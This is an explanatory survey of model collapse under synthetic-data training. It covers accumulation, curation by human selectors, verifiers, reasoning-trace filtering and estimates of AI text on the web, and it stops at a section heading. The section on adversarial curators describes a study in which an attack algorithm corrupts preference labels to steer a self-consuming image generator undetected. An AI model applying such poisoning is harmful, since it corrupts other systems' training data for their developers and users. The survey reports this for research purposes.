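In an image experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, quality fell quickly even though earlier data were kept. Each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already contained, so the newest batch always made up two thirds of the training set instead of a shrinking share. An error repeated in each generation would therefore have been diluted only a little. This suggests that keeping human data protects a model much less when the volume of synthetic data grows very fast.

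Developers who keep all their data may still be unable to train on all of it. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared replacement, full accumulation and accumulation with a fixed training budget for bell curves, kernel density estimation and the fine-tuning of language models. In all three settings, replacement led to collapse, full accumulation kept the test loss stable, and accumulation with a fixed budget led to a gradual decline in performance. Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, write that the loss with a fixed budget appears to stabilise but that nobody had proved it. In the letter-length calculation, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and then levels off, which gives some reason to expect a plateau, at least for simple models.

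### A lasting penalty and a bounded error

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It reports that even 1% synthetic data can cause model collapse, and that adding human data doesn't prevent it unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

Their setting is also linear regression, but with a single round of training on n examples. A share p₂ of the examples is synthetic, with labels that follow a somewhat different rule from the real ones. The average squared difference between the two rules is c². If the number of examples is much larger than the number of inputs, the test error is approximately

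$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\, c^2$$

More data shrink the first term but do not change the second. With 100 inputs, σ² = c² = 1 and 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001. The first term falls to that level at a million examples. Before then, the synthetic data make little difference, and afterwards more data bring hardly any improvement. With 10% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01, and the improvement stalls at around 10,000 examples.

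Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that a model stops benefiting from more data. A model whose training data is 1% synthetic may still be excellent, but its error can't fall below a certain level, while the error of a model trained entirely on human data could.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over the generations. The letter example shows that both findings can hold for the same loop. After 100 generations of accumulation, the pool contains 10,000 letters and the typical error is 0.13, which is within the π²/6 limit. But 10,000 human letters would have given a typical error of 0.01, so the error is nearly 13 times what it could have been. It is even slightly larger than the 0.10 from the original 100 human letters alone. In this example, accumulation limits the harm from synthetic data, but the synthetic data never improve the estimate.

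The right comparison depends on what the developers could have done instead. If they could have collected 10,000 human letters, or reliably filtered out the synthetic ones, the penalty is a real loss. But if no more human text exists, an all-human dataset of the same size is an unfair standard.

The two analyses also treat the quality of the synthetic data differently. Dohmatob and colleagues keep c² fixed as the dataset grows. In an accumulate loop that starts with more human data, the first model is more accurate, so its output is closer to the human distribution and c² is smaller. A fixed c² suits a large amount of synthetic text from a source with a persistent fault, such as an older model that gets the same facts wrong every time.

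Dohmatob and colleagues tested their predictions on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters or more. For the digits, the benefit of extra training data levelled off as the synthetic share rose, which matches the formula. For language, moderate amounts of synthetic data delayed the improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau to follow. The GPT-2 models trained on BabiStories, which are stories written by another model, so this experiment also lacked human text.

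They also found that a larger model can be more vulnerable. Among the GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, the deeper ones had lower loss up to about 10 billion tokens, but the shallower ones had lower loss beyond about 30 billion. Extra capacity can help a model reproduce the faults of its source more exactly. But their theory allows for larger models to be less vulnerable when they are very large relative to their dataset, so the result doesn't show that vulnerability always increases with size.

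Schaeffer and colleagues respond to such warnings partly by arguing that researchers mean different things by "collapse". Their clearest example is an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues on generating faces, which kept the original photographs in the training data. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues took this curve as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against.

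They also argue that research should count for more if it resembles how developers train leading models, with growing datasets, improving quality control and synthetic data that accumulate alongside human data. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. On that basis, they predict that average performance will neither fall catastrophically nor worsen without limit, but they expect some of the tails to disappear.

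That prediction about average performance fits most of the evidence on accumulation. However, Schaeffer and several co-authors also wrote the main studies showing that accumulation works, so their assessment of the literature is not independent. Their conditions also describe pretraining on web data, whereas a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes on a model's newest outputs is closer to a replace loop.

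### Conditions for a stable accumulate loop

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) independently support accumulating data, but they warn that Dey and Donoho fix the number of generations and then let the amount of data grow without limit. The human share of the data therefore can't approach zero; with ten generations, for example, it is always a tenth. Barzilai and Shamir wanted a guarantee that holds for a finite dataset even as the human share approaches zero.

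They analyse maximum likelihood estimation, in which each model picks the parameters that make its training data most probable. Let θ* be the true parameters, d their number and n the number of samples added per generation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model of generation T satisfies

$$\big\|\theta^{(T)} - \theta^{*}\big\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain T, so the bound is the same after ten generations as after ten thousand. The number of samples per generation must increase with T, but only as a power of log T. The constant C depends on the model, and Barzilai and Shamir don't give a value for it, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how close a particular language model would stay to its source.

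The guarantee also requires the model's probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters. Every parameter setting must allow the same set of outputs, and the data must carry enough information to distinguish nearby settings.

Without such conditions, accumulation does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir constructed families of distributions in which a model learns accurately from real data, but repeated training still leads to collapse even though the real data stay in the pool. In one construction, the first model is very accurate, but the second already has a substantial chance of being far off.

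They are artificial, though, and Barzilai and Shamir believe that ordinary neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. Language models give every token some probability, which satisfies the requirement about possible outputs. The requirement about informative data looks harder to satisfy, because many different settings of a large network's parameters can produce almost the same text. The experiments on small language models found no sudden failure under accumulation, but few ran for more than a handful of generations.

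### One human example per generation

Very little human data may be enough to prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes bell curves and coin flips. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) analyse a loop in which each model trains on M samples from its predecessor and m samples from an outside source, and both sets are then discarded. With no outside samples, maximum likelihood leads to collapse. A single outside sample in every generation can prevent it, even if M is very large.

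For a large M, they show that the model's parameters θ keep moving but settle into a stable distribution,

$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)^{2u}\, e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where q is the outside source. The factor p₀ represents a prior, meaning a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, and u is 1 if the developers use one and 0 if they don't. The exponential makes a model less likely the further it is from the source in KL divergence.

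In the letter-length example, using one human letter per generation and no prior gives a typical error of about 0.71, whether that letter is mixed with a thousand synthetic letters or a billion. Adding synthetic letters reduces the human letter's influence on the mean, but it also reduces the random change in the mean from one generation to the next, and these effects cancel out. The mean no longer drifts indefinitely, so the loop avoids collapse, but the mean is only about as accurate as an average of two human letters.

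The work appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. Live Science reported in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that adding a single human-made data point to the training data can avert collapse. The proof requires one such point in every generation, though the report could be read as meaning one in total. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test whether the principle holds for larger and more complex models. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

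A prior can also prevent collapse in some cases, without any outside data. Developers often add one through regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values. But when m is 0, the human distribution drops out of the formula and only the prior remains. The model stays varied and stable, but its final state depends on the developers' assumptions rather than on what people wrote. In one example, however, which models counts of events, the loop with a prior still collapsed to zero until outside data were added.

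### Rare items when the average error is stable

None of these limits on average error protects a particular rare item. Suppose the original 100 human texts include one in Cornish. In an accumulate loop, that text never leaves the pool, so Cornish can't disappear completely the way it does under replacement. Its share can grow, but it can also shrink a great deal. In about 6% of cases, none of the next nine synthetic batches contains any Cornish, and the share drops from 1% to 0.1%.

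When 10% of each training set is fresh human data, Cornish repeatedly disappears and returns. If 1% of human texts are in Cornish, a Cornish text appears among the 10 fresh ones in about one generation out of ten. The new model may copy it for a while and then lose it. In the long run, the training set contains no Cornish in about two-thirds of generations, compared with 37% of all-human samples of the same size. With only one human text per generation, Cornish is missing in about 90% of generations. Larger datasets don't change these odds for an item that appears once per training set on average, such as one that people write once in a billion texts when the set contains a billion.

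The face experiment shows a similar loss in a trained model. After several generations of accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. However, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the model real photographs to rebuild, it reproduced glasses and hats accurately. They suggest that these details had come to take up a smaller part of the range the model samples from, so it rarely generated them.

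Schaeffer and colleagues note that the loss of tails may fall hardest on marginalised groups, whose language and circumstances make up a small part of the data. The proofs about different data pools concern only average loss, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the choice of pool to the other definitions of collapse. It therefore remains largely unknown whether the tails survive when average loss is stable.

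Keeping the original data preserves only what the sample contained. An item that appears in one human text out of 10,000 has a 1% chance of being in the first 100 collected. If it isn't there, storing those 100 texts won't help a model learn it, and developers would have to keep collecting new human texts.

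## How selecting outputs gives drift a direction

Chance alone is as likely to push a model one way as another. But if a person, a score or a program keeps only some of the outputs, each generation moves towards whatever the selector favours.

Much of the synthetic material online has already been selected in this way. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the pictures users picked, which may differ from what Midjourney usually produces.

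### A preference that compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turn this into a mathematical model. A generative model produces K outputs, and a person picks one for the next training set. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it, and the chance that the person picks output k is

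$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The quantity e^r therefore acts as a selection weight. Given two outputs, people are twice as likely to pick the one with twice the weight. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large and the new model learns their distribution perfectly, one round changes the probability of every output as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

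The denominator is the average weight of the current outputs, so any output with an above-average weight becomes more common.

Suppose a model gives advice, and 10% of its answers are blunt while the rest are tactful. If each blunt answer is twice as likely to be selected as each tactful one, the ratio of blunt to tactful answers starts at 1 to 9 and doubles every round. Blunt answers make up 18% after one round and 47% after three. After ten rounds the ratio is 1,024 to 9, so about 99% of answers are blunt. Yet the people selecting the answers have only a moderate preference for blunt ones, and if shown one of each type, they would still choose the tactful one a third of the time.

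Offering fewer options slows this down, because people can't choose a blunt answer if none of the options is blunt. With two options per choice, the same preference raises the share of blunt answers to about 73% after ten rounds. With K options per choice, no output can become more than K times as common in a single round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop continues until only the outputs with the highest reward are left. Their theorem assumes that the reward has an upper limit, that the first model gives some probability to the outputs that reach it, and that every new model matches the selected data exactly. The final distribution is the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs, so answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original relative frequencies. In a real loop with finite samples, chance would gradually eliminate some of them. An answer that the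 first model never gives can't appear later, even if people would have liked it.

They also show how the speed depends on variety. Writing r* for the highest reward, the average weight grows in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The variance measures how much the current outputs differ in appeal. Selection depends on these differences and removes them as it proceeds.

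To illustrate the theorem, Ferbach and colleagues took an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. They used a classifier in place of human selectors, and the reward was the probability it assigned to "aeroplane". After ten rounds, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes.

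This kind of drift can bring a model closer to people in one respect while taking it further away in another. If people write blunt answers 10% of the time, a model that writes them 99% of the time is far from how people write, but it may be closer to what they want to read. The selectors also may not represent people in general. Ferbach and colleagues mention Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of rated synthetic images later used to train an automatic filter for other image collections. According to its documentation, the raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

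### Human data and the KL penalty as anchors

Suppose half of each round's training data is the original human data, in which 10% of answers are blunt, and the other half consists of the people's picks. The share of blunt answers, p, stops changing when

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which gives exactly 25%. The preference still has an effect, but it no longer compounds without limit, because the human data pull the model back in every round.

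The size of the human share matters much more with selection than with random drift, where one human letter per generation was enough to stop the mean from wandering indefinitely. Under selection, a human share of 10% lets blunt answers rise to 82%, and a share of 0.1% lets them reach 99.8%, so tactful answers barely survive.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for this mixture. The average selection weight always ends up higher than in the human data, as long as people prefer some outputs to others. The KL divergence from the human data also stays below a fixed limit, but they prove this only for synthetic shares below 1/K, where K is the number of options per choice. With four options, as on Midjourney, the guarantee requires people to supply more than three quarters of the training data. It doesn't cover the half-human example for any number of options, although calculating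 that example directly shows that it settles.

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback often hold a model in place in a different way. They maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{solved by}\quad \pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

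The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the selection loop with large K, every round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales, so after t rounds it is proportional to

$$p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The two expressions match when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs therefore have the same result as maximising the reward with a penalty weight of 0.1, even though nobody calculates a reward or tries to maximise one. The equivalent penalty gets weaker with each round.

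Human data in the training mix and a KL penalty therefore both limit how far selection moves the model. In the advice example, making half the data human has the same effect on blunt answers as a penalty weight of about 0.63. The model stops at a point it would pass between the first and second rounds under selection alone.

Mixing in human data and adding a KL penalty have different effects on rare text. If half the data is human, every kind of text keeps at least half its human frequency, even if selectors never pick it. A KL penalty sets no such minimum. Suppose 1% of human letters are in Cornish and selectors give them a tenth of the weight of other letters. Half-human data would keep Cornish at just over 0.5%, while a penalty weight of 0.63 would let it fall to about 0.03%. The penalty also keeps the model close to the reference model rather than directly to human text, so it can't restore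 anything the reference model has lost.

### Selectors who disagree or cheat

So far, all the selectors have had the same tastes. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of them follow a different reward, written r̃. These selectors might be careless, or a rival company might have hired them to do damage. With a large number of options, the update becomes

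$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

In the advice example, suppose the first group prefers blunt answers by two to one and the second group prefers tactful ones just as strongly. If the second group makes up a third of the selectors or less, it only slows the spread of blunt answers, which still take over. If it makes up 40%, blunt answers settle at 80% of the output, and at 50% the two types share the output equally. Once two thirds of selectors prefer tact, blunt answers disappear. Disagreement among selectors can therefore preserve variety that a uniform preference would destroy, but only if the minority is large enough.

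Wei and Zhang prove that the ordinary users' average selection weight keeps rising as long as the two groups' weights have a positive covariance, meaning they tend to be high for the same outputs. If the covariance is negative, the average may still rise, but this is no longer guaranteed. In the advice example, the groups want opposite things, and the majority still wins when the minority is small.

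An attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt can do more harm than the same number of people with contrary tastes. Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes and liked aeroplanes best. When they reversed a random 20% of the preference labels, the generator still made a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars, although the results varied a lot between runs. When they reversed 20% chosen by an attack algorithm, the generator made mostly classes near the bottom of the ranking, such as horses and ships.

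Image quality did not fall noticeably, so a developer looking for blurred or distorted pictures would have found little wrong. Adding real photographs to the training data brought the class proportions closer to those of the original collection, but it didn't bring back the aeroplanes. One would expect this from an anchor, since it holds a model near the human data, which may not be what users prefer.

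Developers could try to remove suspicious selections, but Wei and Zhang point out that this could also remove the real preferences of minority groups. Their attack also includes a penalty for looking unusual, which would make it harder to detect. But they assume the attacker knows how many of the corrupted choices will reach the training data, which a real attacker might not know.

### Models that feed one another

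A model may also train on outputs that people selected for a different model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that exchange data, each with its own users and reward. They find that more human selection can lower a model's score with its users in this setting, although it improves the score of an isolated model.

One reason is feedback. Suppose a text model writes captions for an image model, which in turn makes pictures for the text model to describe. People pick captions that are clear and short, which directly raises clarity by 1 point and brevity by 1 point. But shorter captions leave out detail, so the image model learns to make vaguer pictures, and vague pictures are hard to describe clearly. Say that half of any gain in brevity comes back to the text model as further brevity, and that each point of brevity costs 0.75 points of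 clarity. Brevity b and clarity c then settle where

$$b = 1 + 0.5\,b = 2, \qquad c = 1 - 0.75\,b = -0.5$$

People consistently chose clearer captions, and the captions became less clear.

The numbers in this example are invented. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with the same kind of reversal, but its feedback is so strong that repeated training would move the models away from the calculated stable point. Their general theorem covers systems that do converge and requires the models to influence each other only weakly.

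Their test on real image generators depends less on such assumptions. One generator's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each training set began as half real photographs and half selected synthetic images. The researchers then raised the share of selected images in the warm generator's training set from 50% to 60%. This made its images warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but lowered its score in a setting where more of that data did.

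Some of the additional "human-selected" images reflected the other users' taste for cool colours, which helps explain the result. The extra images also reduced the share of real photographs from 50% to 40%, so the real photographs did less to limit drift. Developers who collect popular synthetic images from the web may struggle to account for such effects, because datasets seldom record whose preferences shaped them.

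In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, a chain of data leading back to a stable source can protect models from collapse. That analysis has no selection, and all its models try to learn the same distribution, so such a chain may not be enough when selectors along it have conflicting aims.

### Keeping only the most typical outputs

A selector with no unusual preferences can still cause damage if it has too little information. For example, a hospital might check synthetic patient records against its own small archive and keep the ones that look most realistic. It would then discard records of conditions it rarely treats, because they would look unrealistic.

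Qiao, Du and colleagues prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) that selecting outputs can cause collapse even in an accumulate loop. In their analysis, the data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions, and developers keep the outputs closest to a target. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, in proportion to a negative power of the number of generations.

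In the letter-length example, suppose the pool starts with 100 human letters. In each generation, the model writes 200 letters, and the developers add the 100 whose length is closest to the true average. Without selection, accumulation would preserve about 98% of the original variance in the long run. With selection, only about 2% remains after 100 generations, and about half of that comes from the original human letters. The developers used the correct average, so the extra loss comes entirely from preferring letters close to it.

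An accumulate loop's main weakness in this situation is that the human share keeps shrinking. If people wrote half of every training set, the variance would settle at about 54% of the original. Another remedy, which Qiao and colleagues suggest for institutions that can't share private records, is to calculate a common reference from several archives without exchanging the raw data. In their experiments, selecting with this broader reference reduced the loss of diversity. Their proof assumes a bell curve and a score with a single local peak, so the exact rate may not apply to language models.

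### What a verifier adds

Selection can also improve a model if the selector has information that the model lacks. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studied a small neural network trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard algebra problem with a definite answer. The network's top answer was within 1% of the truth only 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time. But the network couldn't identify the good candidates, and accuracy was still only 19% when its own probabilities decided which one to use.

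A verifier can. Suppose a fraction p of synthetic answers is wrong, and a verifier accepts correct answers with probability φ (here no longer a share of selectors) and wrong ones with probability ψ. After checking, correct answers outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would pass this test even if almost three quarters of the raw answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier with unlimited data, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at this threshold. Real training is more gradual, but in their experiments p* still predicted well which verifier would produce the better model.

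A new network trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic eigenvalue problems did worse than the network that generated them, but adding a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy.

They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 to summarise news. The best verifier compared each synthetic summary with one written by a professional and kept those that shared the most words. A model trained on the best eighth of the synthetic summaries did better than one trained on the entire set of human summaries. The verifier still needed a human summary of every article, but these summaries were used to select the training text instead of being the training text.

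A model that writes better is not necessarily a better verifier. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it chose which of Llama-2's summaries to keep, it did about as well as random selection. Llama-2's own choices worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from.

Feng and colleagues studied a single round of checking. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study many rounds with a verifier whose knowledge is imperfect. They work with linear regression, and their verifier accepts any example that fits its own estimate of the right parameters closely enough. Checking usually helps in the early rounds because it removes random error. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which they call the verifier's knowledge centre. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model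 converges, but the model still converges to the same estimate.

For example, suppose a model underestimates the average length of letters by 0.1 standard deviations, while the verifier overestimates it by 0.3. Over successive rounds, the model's average rises past the true value and stops at 0.3 too high. A developer who tested the model after a few rounds would find an improvement, but much later would find it worse than at the start. If the verifier had overestimated the length by only 0.05, the final model would have been better than the first.

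Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, the digits became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, they degraded badly. The verifier added information missing from the 500 images, but the theory implies that improvement stops once the model has learned that information.

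### Checking the answer but not the reasoning

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifier with almost no bias, such as a known solution or a test that runs the code. A common method is to have a model write several reasoning traces for a problem, each containing the steps and the result, and then fine-tune the model on the traces that reach the correct answer. The data are synthetic and the training is ordinary next-token prediction, but the method closely resembles outcome-based reinforcement learning.

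To see why, let R(x) be 1 if trace x ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average of R, and the direction in which it should adjust the model's parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The gradient of log p on the right is the adjustment that makes trace x more likely. The formula averages these adjustments over everything the model writes, but R is 0 for failures, so only the successful traces contribute. Fine-tuning on the successful traces gives the same average up to a constant factor, so the first small step of both methods goes in the same direction.

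Fine-tuning then continues with the same batch of traces, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones and usually makes failed traces less likely as well. Yi and colleagues also note a difference in aims, since reinforcement learning maximises a reward and their own loop tries to recover the true distribution of the data. But a verifier that checks only the final answer provides no information about how people reason, so the loop can't recover that part of the distribution.

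Two traces with the same correct answer get the same score, even if one is a careful explanation and the other contains two errors that happen to cancel. So any mixture of correct traces gets the maximum score. The mixture the model ends up with depends on where it started, which samples it drew and which features correlate with success.

Suppose half of a model's traces are in full sentences and half are in terse notation. The terse ones are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%. After one round of filtering for correctness, 60% of the training traces are terse. If the developers use new problems in every round and these success rates stay the same, the ratio of terse to full-sentence traces grows by half each round. After ten rounds, 98% of the traces are terse, although nobody scored the style. An arbitrary quirk, such as mentioning goblins, could spread in the same way if it happened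 to accompany correct answers. This may be one reason reasoning text can turn strange under reinforcement learning. A property unrelated to success would not move in any particular direction, but it could still drift by chance.

Ferbach and colleagues observed this kind of side effect in another experiment with CIFAR-10. They rewarded images according to how confident the classifier was, whichever of the ten classes it chose. The proportions of the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When a third of the training data was selected synthetic images and the rest was real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

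Both anchors also cover properties that a check doesn't score. A KL penalty applies to the whole text, so for a given problem, the optimal model under the penalty produces correct traces in the same proportions relative to one another as the reference model. Human examples in the training mix keep pulling the style of reasoning towards the way people write. Without either anchor, a check on final answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in a form that people would recognise.

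## How developers use synthetic data in practice

The synthetic text that developers collect by accident from the web comes from many models and is usually unlabeled. When developers generate text themselves, they choose the model, the instructions and how much human writing to mix with it.

### Machine-written text on the web

Estimates of how many web pages contain AI text range from a tenth to three quarters, partly because researchers have counted different things.

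*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-writing detector. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In a separate check, it made no mistakes on passages of more than 50 words, but the check used only 20 AI passages and 20 human ones in each length range. With a sample that small, a detector that misses 14% of AI passages would still classify all 20 correctly about once in 20 attempts.

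The share should be lower among all web pages, since many predate ChatGPT. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, a free version of the detector, and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, reports that this version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and agreed with the commercial version 96% of the time, although high agreement is easy to reach when humans wrote most of the pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. That matches Dolezal and colleagues' figure, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and those pages may not be typical.

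Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same web archive, Common Crawl, and the same free detector, together with a second one for English. Yet their estimates for August 2026 are much higher, at 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. On English test data that it had not trained on, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated text. Correcting the Pew figure for these misses and for the 1% of false alarms gives

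$$\frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.725 - 0.01} \approx 0.126$$

or about 13%, so missed text explains only a little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their detector settings flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so they may have caught more lightly edited text as well. It is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain. The estimate for pages with no English, 17%, is shakier still, because the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a test on other languages.

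The highest figure comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025). Of 900,000 new English pages from April 2025, 74.2% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% consisted entirely of it. Law gives no error rate for the AI detector he used, which his employer, the marketing software company Ahrefs, was about to release to its customers.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only English articles and lists. It found that the share generated mainly by AI has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, averaged the results of three detectors. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated and missed fewer than 2% of test articles written by recent models.

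On any of these counts, the web looks like an accumulate loop, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. Even by Graphite's count, people write about half of new articles, so each year also brings a lot of new human data. However, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI websites were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human ones. They found no significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style fell as AI text spread.

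Developers can also keep most AI text out of their training data by using older pages. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used only web archive files dated before 2023 for some of its experiments. A commercial model trained this way would learn nothing from what people have written since.

### Rephrasing human pages

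In rephrasing, developers have a model rewrite web pages in another format, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers. The model might turn a beekeeper's rambling forum post into a numbered guide to treating a sick hive. If the rewrite is accurate, it keeps the facts in the post but loses the beekeeper's voice.

The human-written page also determines the subject. A model that chose its own topics would rarely write about bee diseases, but it will when the page in the prompt is about them. Rephrasing can therefore preserve rare subjects while making the style more uniform.

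*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built such a pipeline. In the standard test, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote web pages that a classifier had scored highly for educational value. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original.

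The format of the rewritten pages made a large difference. Training on pages rewritten as mathematical word problems with worked solutions gave an average score of 15.3 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best existing web dataset. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, so cleaner prose alone wasn't enough to beat that dataset.

Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. They also report that the Nemotron-CC team rephrased two trillion tokens, and that pretraining for several recent language models included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

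### Textbooks written from keywords

Textbook-style generation gives the model much less human text to work from. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, write textbooks about random keywords from web pages. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. The keywords kept the topics varied, but the model had to supply the facts.

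Microsoft's Phi models are an early commercial example of training on synthetic data. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that synthetic data is especially good for reasoning but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to hallucinate.

Kang and colleagues also used Mistral-7B to rephrase web pages. Models trained only on the rephrased pages predicted human text about as well as models trained on ordinary web pages, while those trained only on the textbooks did notably worse. Since the same model wrote both kinds of synthetic data, its ability can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the rephrasing prompts included a human-written page, although the instructions and formats also differed.

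### Distillation and checked reasoning

In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model might answer many questions or write whole documents, and the weaker model learns to produce similar text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) mentions Self-Instruct, a method for generating instructions and answers that can teach smaller models to follow instructions.

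Rephrasing can also work as distillation, because the rewriter may add things it learned elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues trained models on educational web pages and on rewrites of such pages by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measured loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. In their largest runs, training only on rewrites instead of only on original pages cut the loss on coding questions from 1.04 to 0.53 and on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80.

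SmolLM2, which rewrote the web pages, had trained on specialized collections of code and mathematics that were better than anything in those pages. Roberts and colleagues infer that the new models learned these subjects more easily from its rewrites than from the original pages. A rewrite can therefore contain human influence from both the page in the prompt and the rewriter's training data.

Fine-tuning on checked reasoning traces comes closest to self-training, since the model being trained can generate the traces itself, as in STaR, an early method. Kang and colleagues note that Meta has described a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between pretraining and post-training.

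*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* reports that successful systems typically kept synthetic data below 20% of the training mix, checked its quality and retained a lot of outside data. But its examples, such as STaR and Self-Instruct, date from 2022 and 2023, and later experiments support larger shares of synthetic data.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

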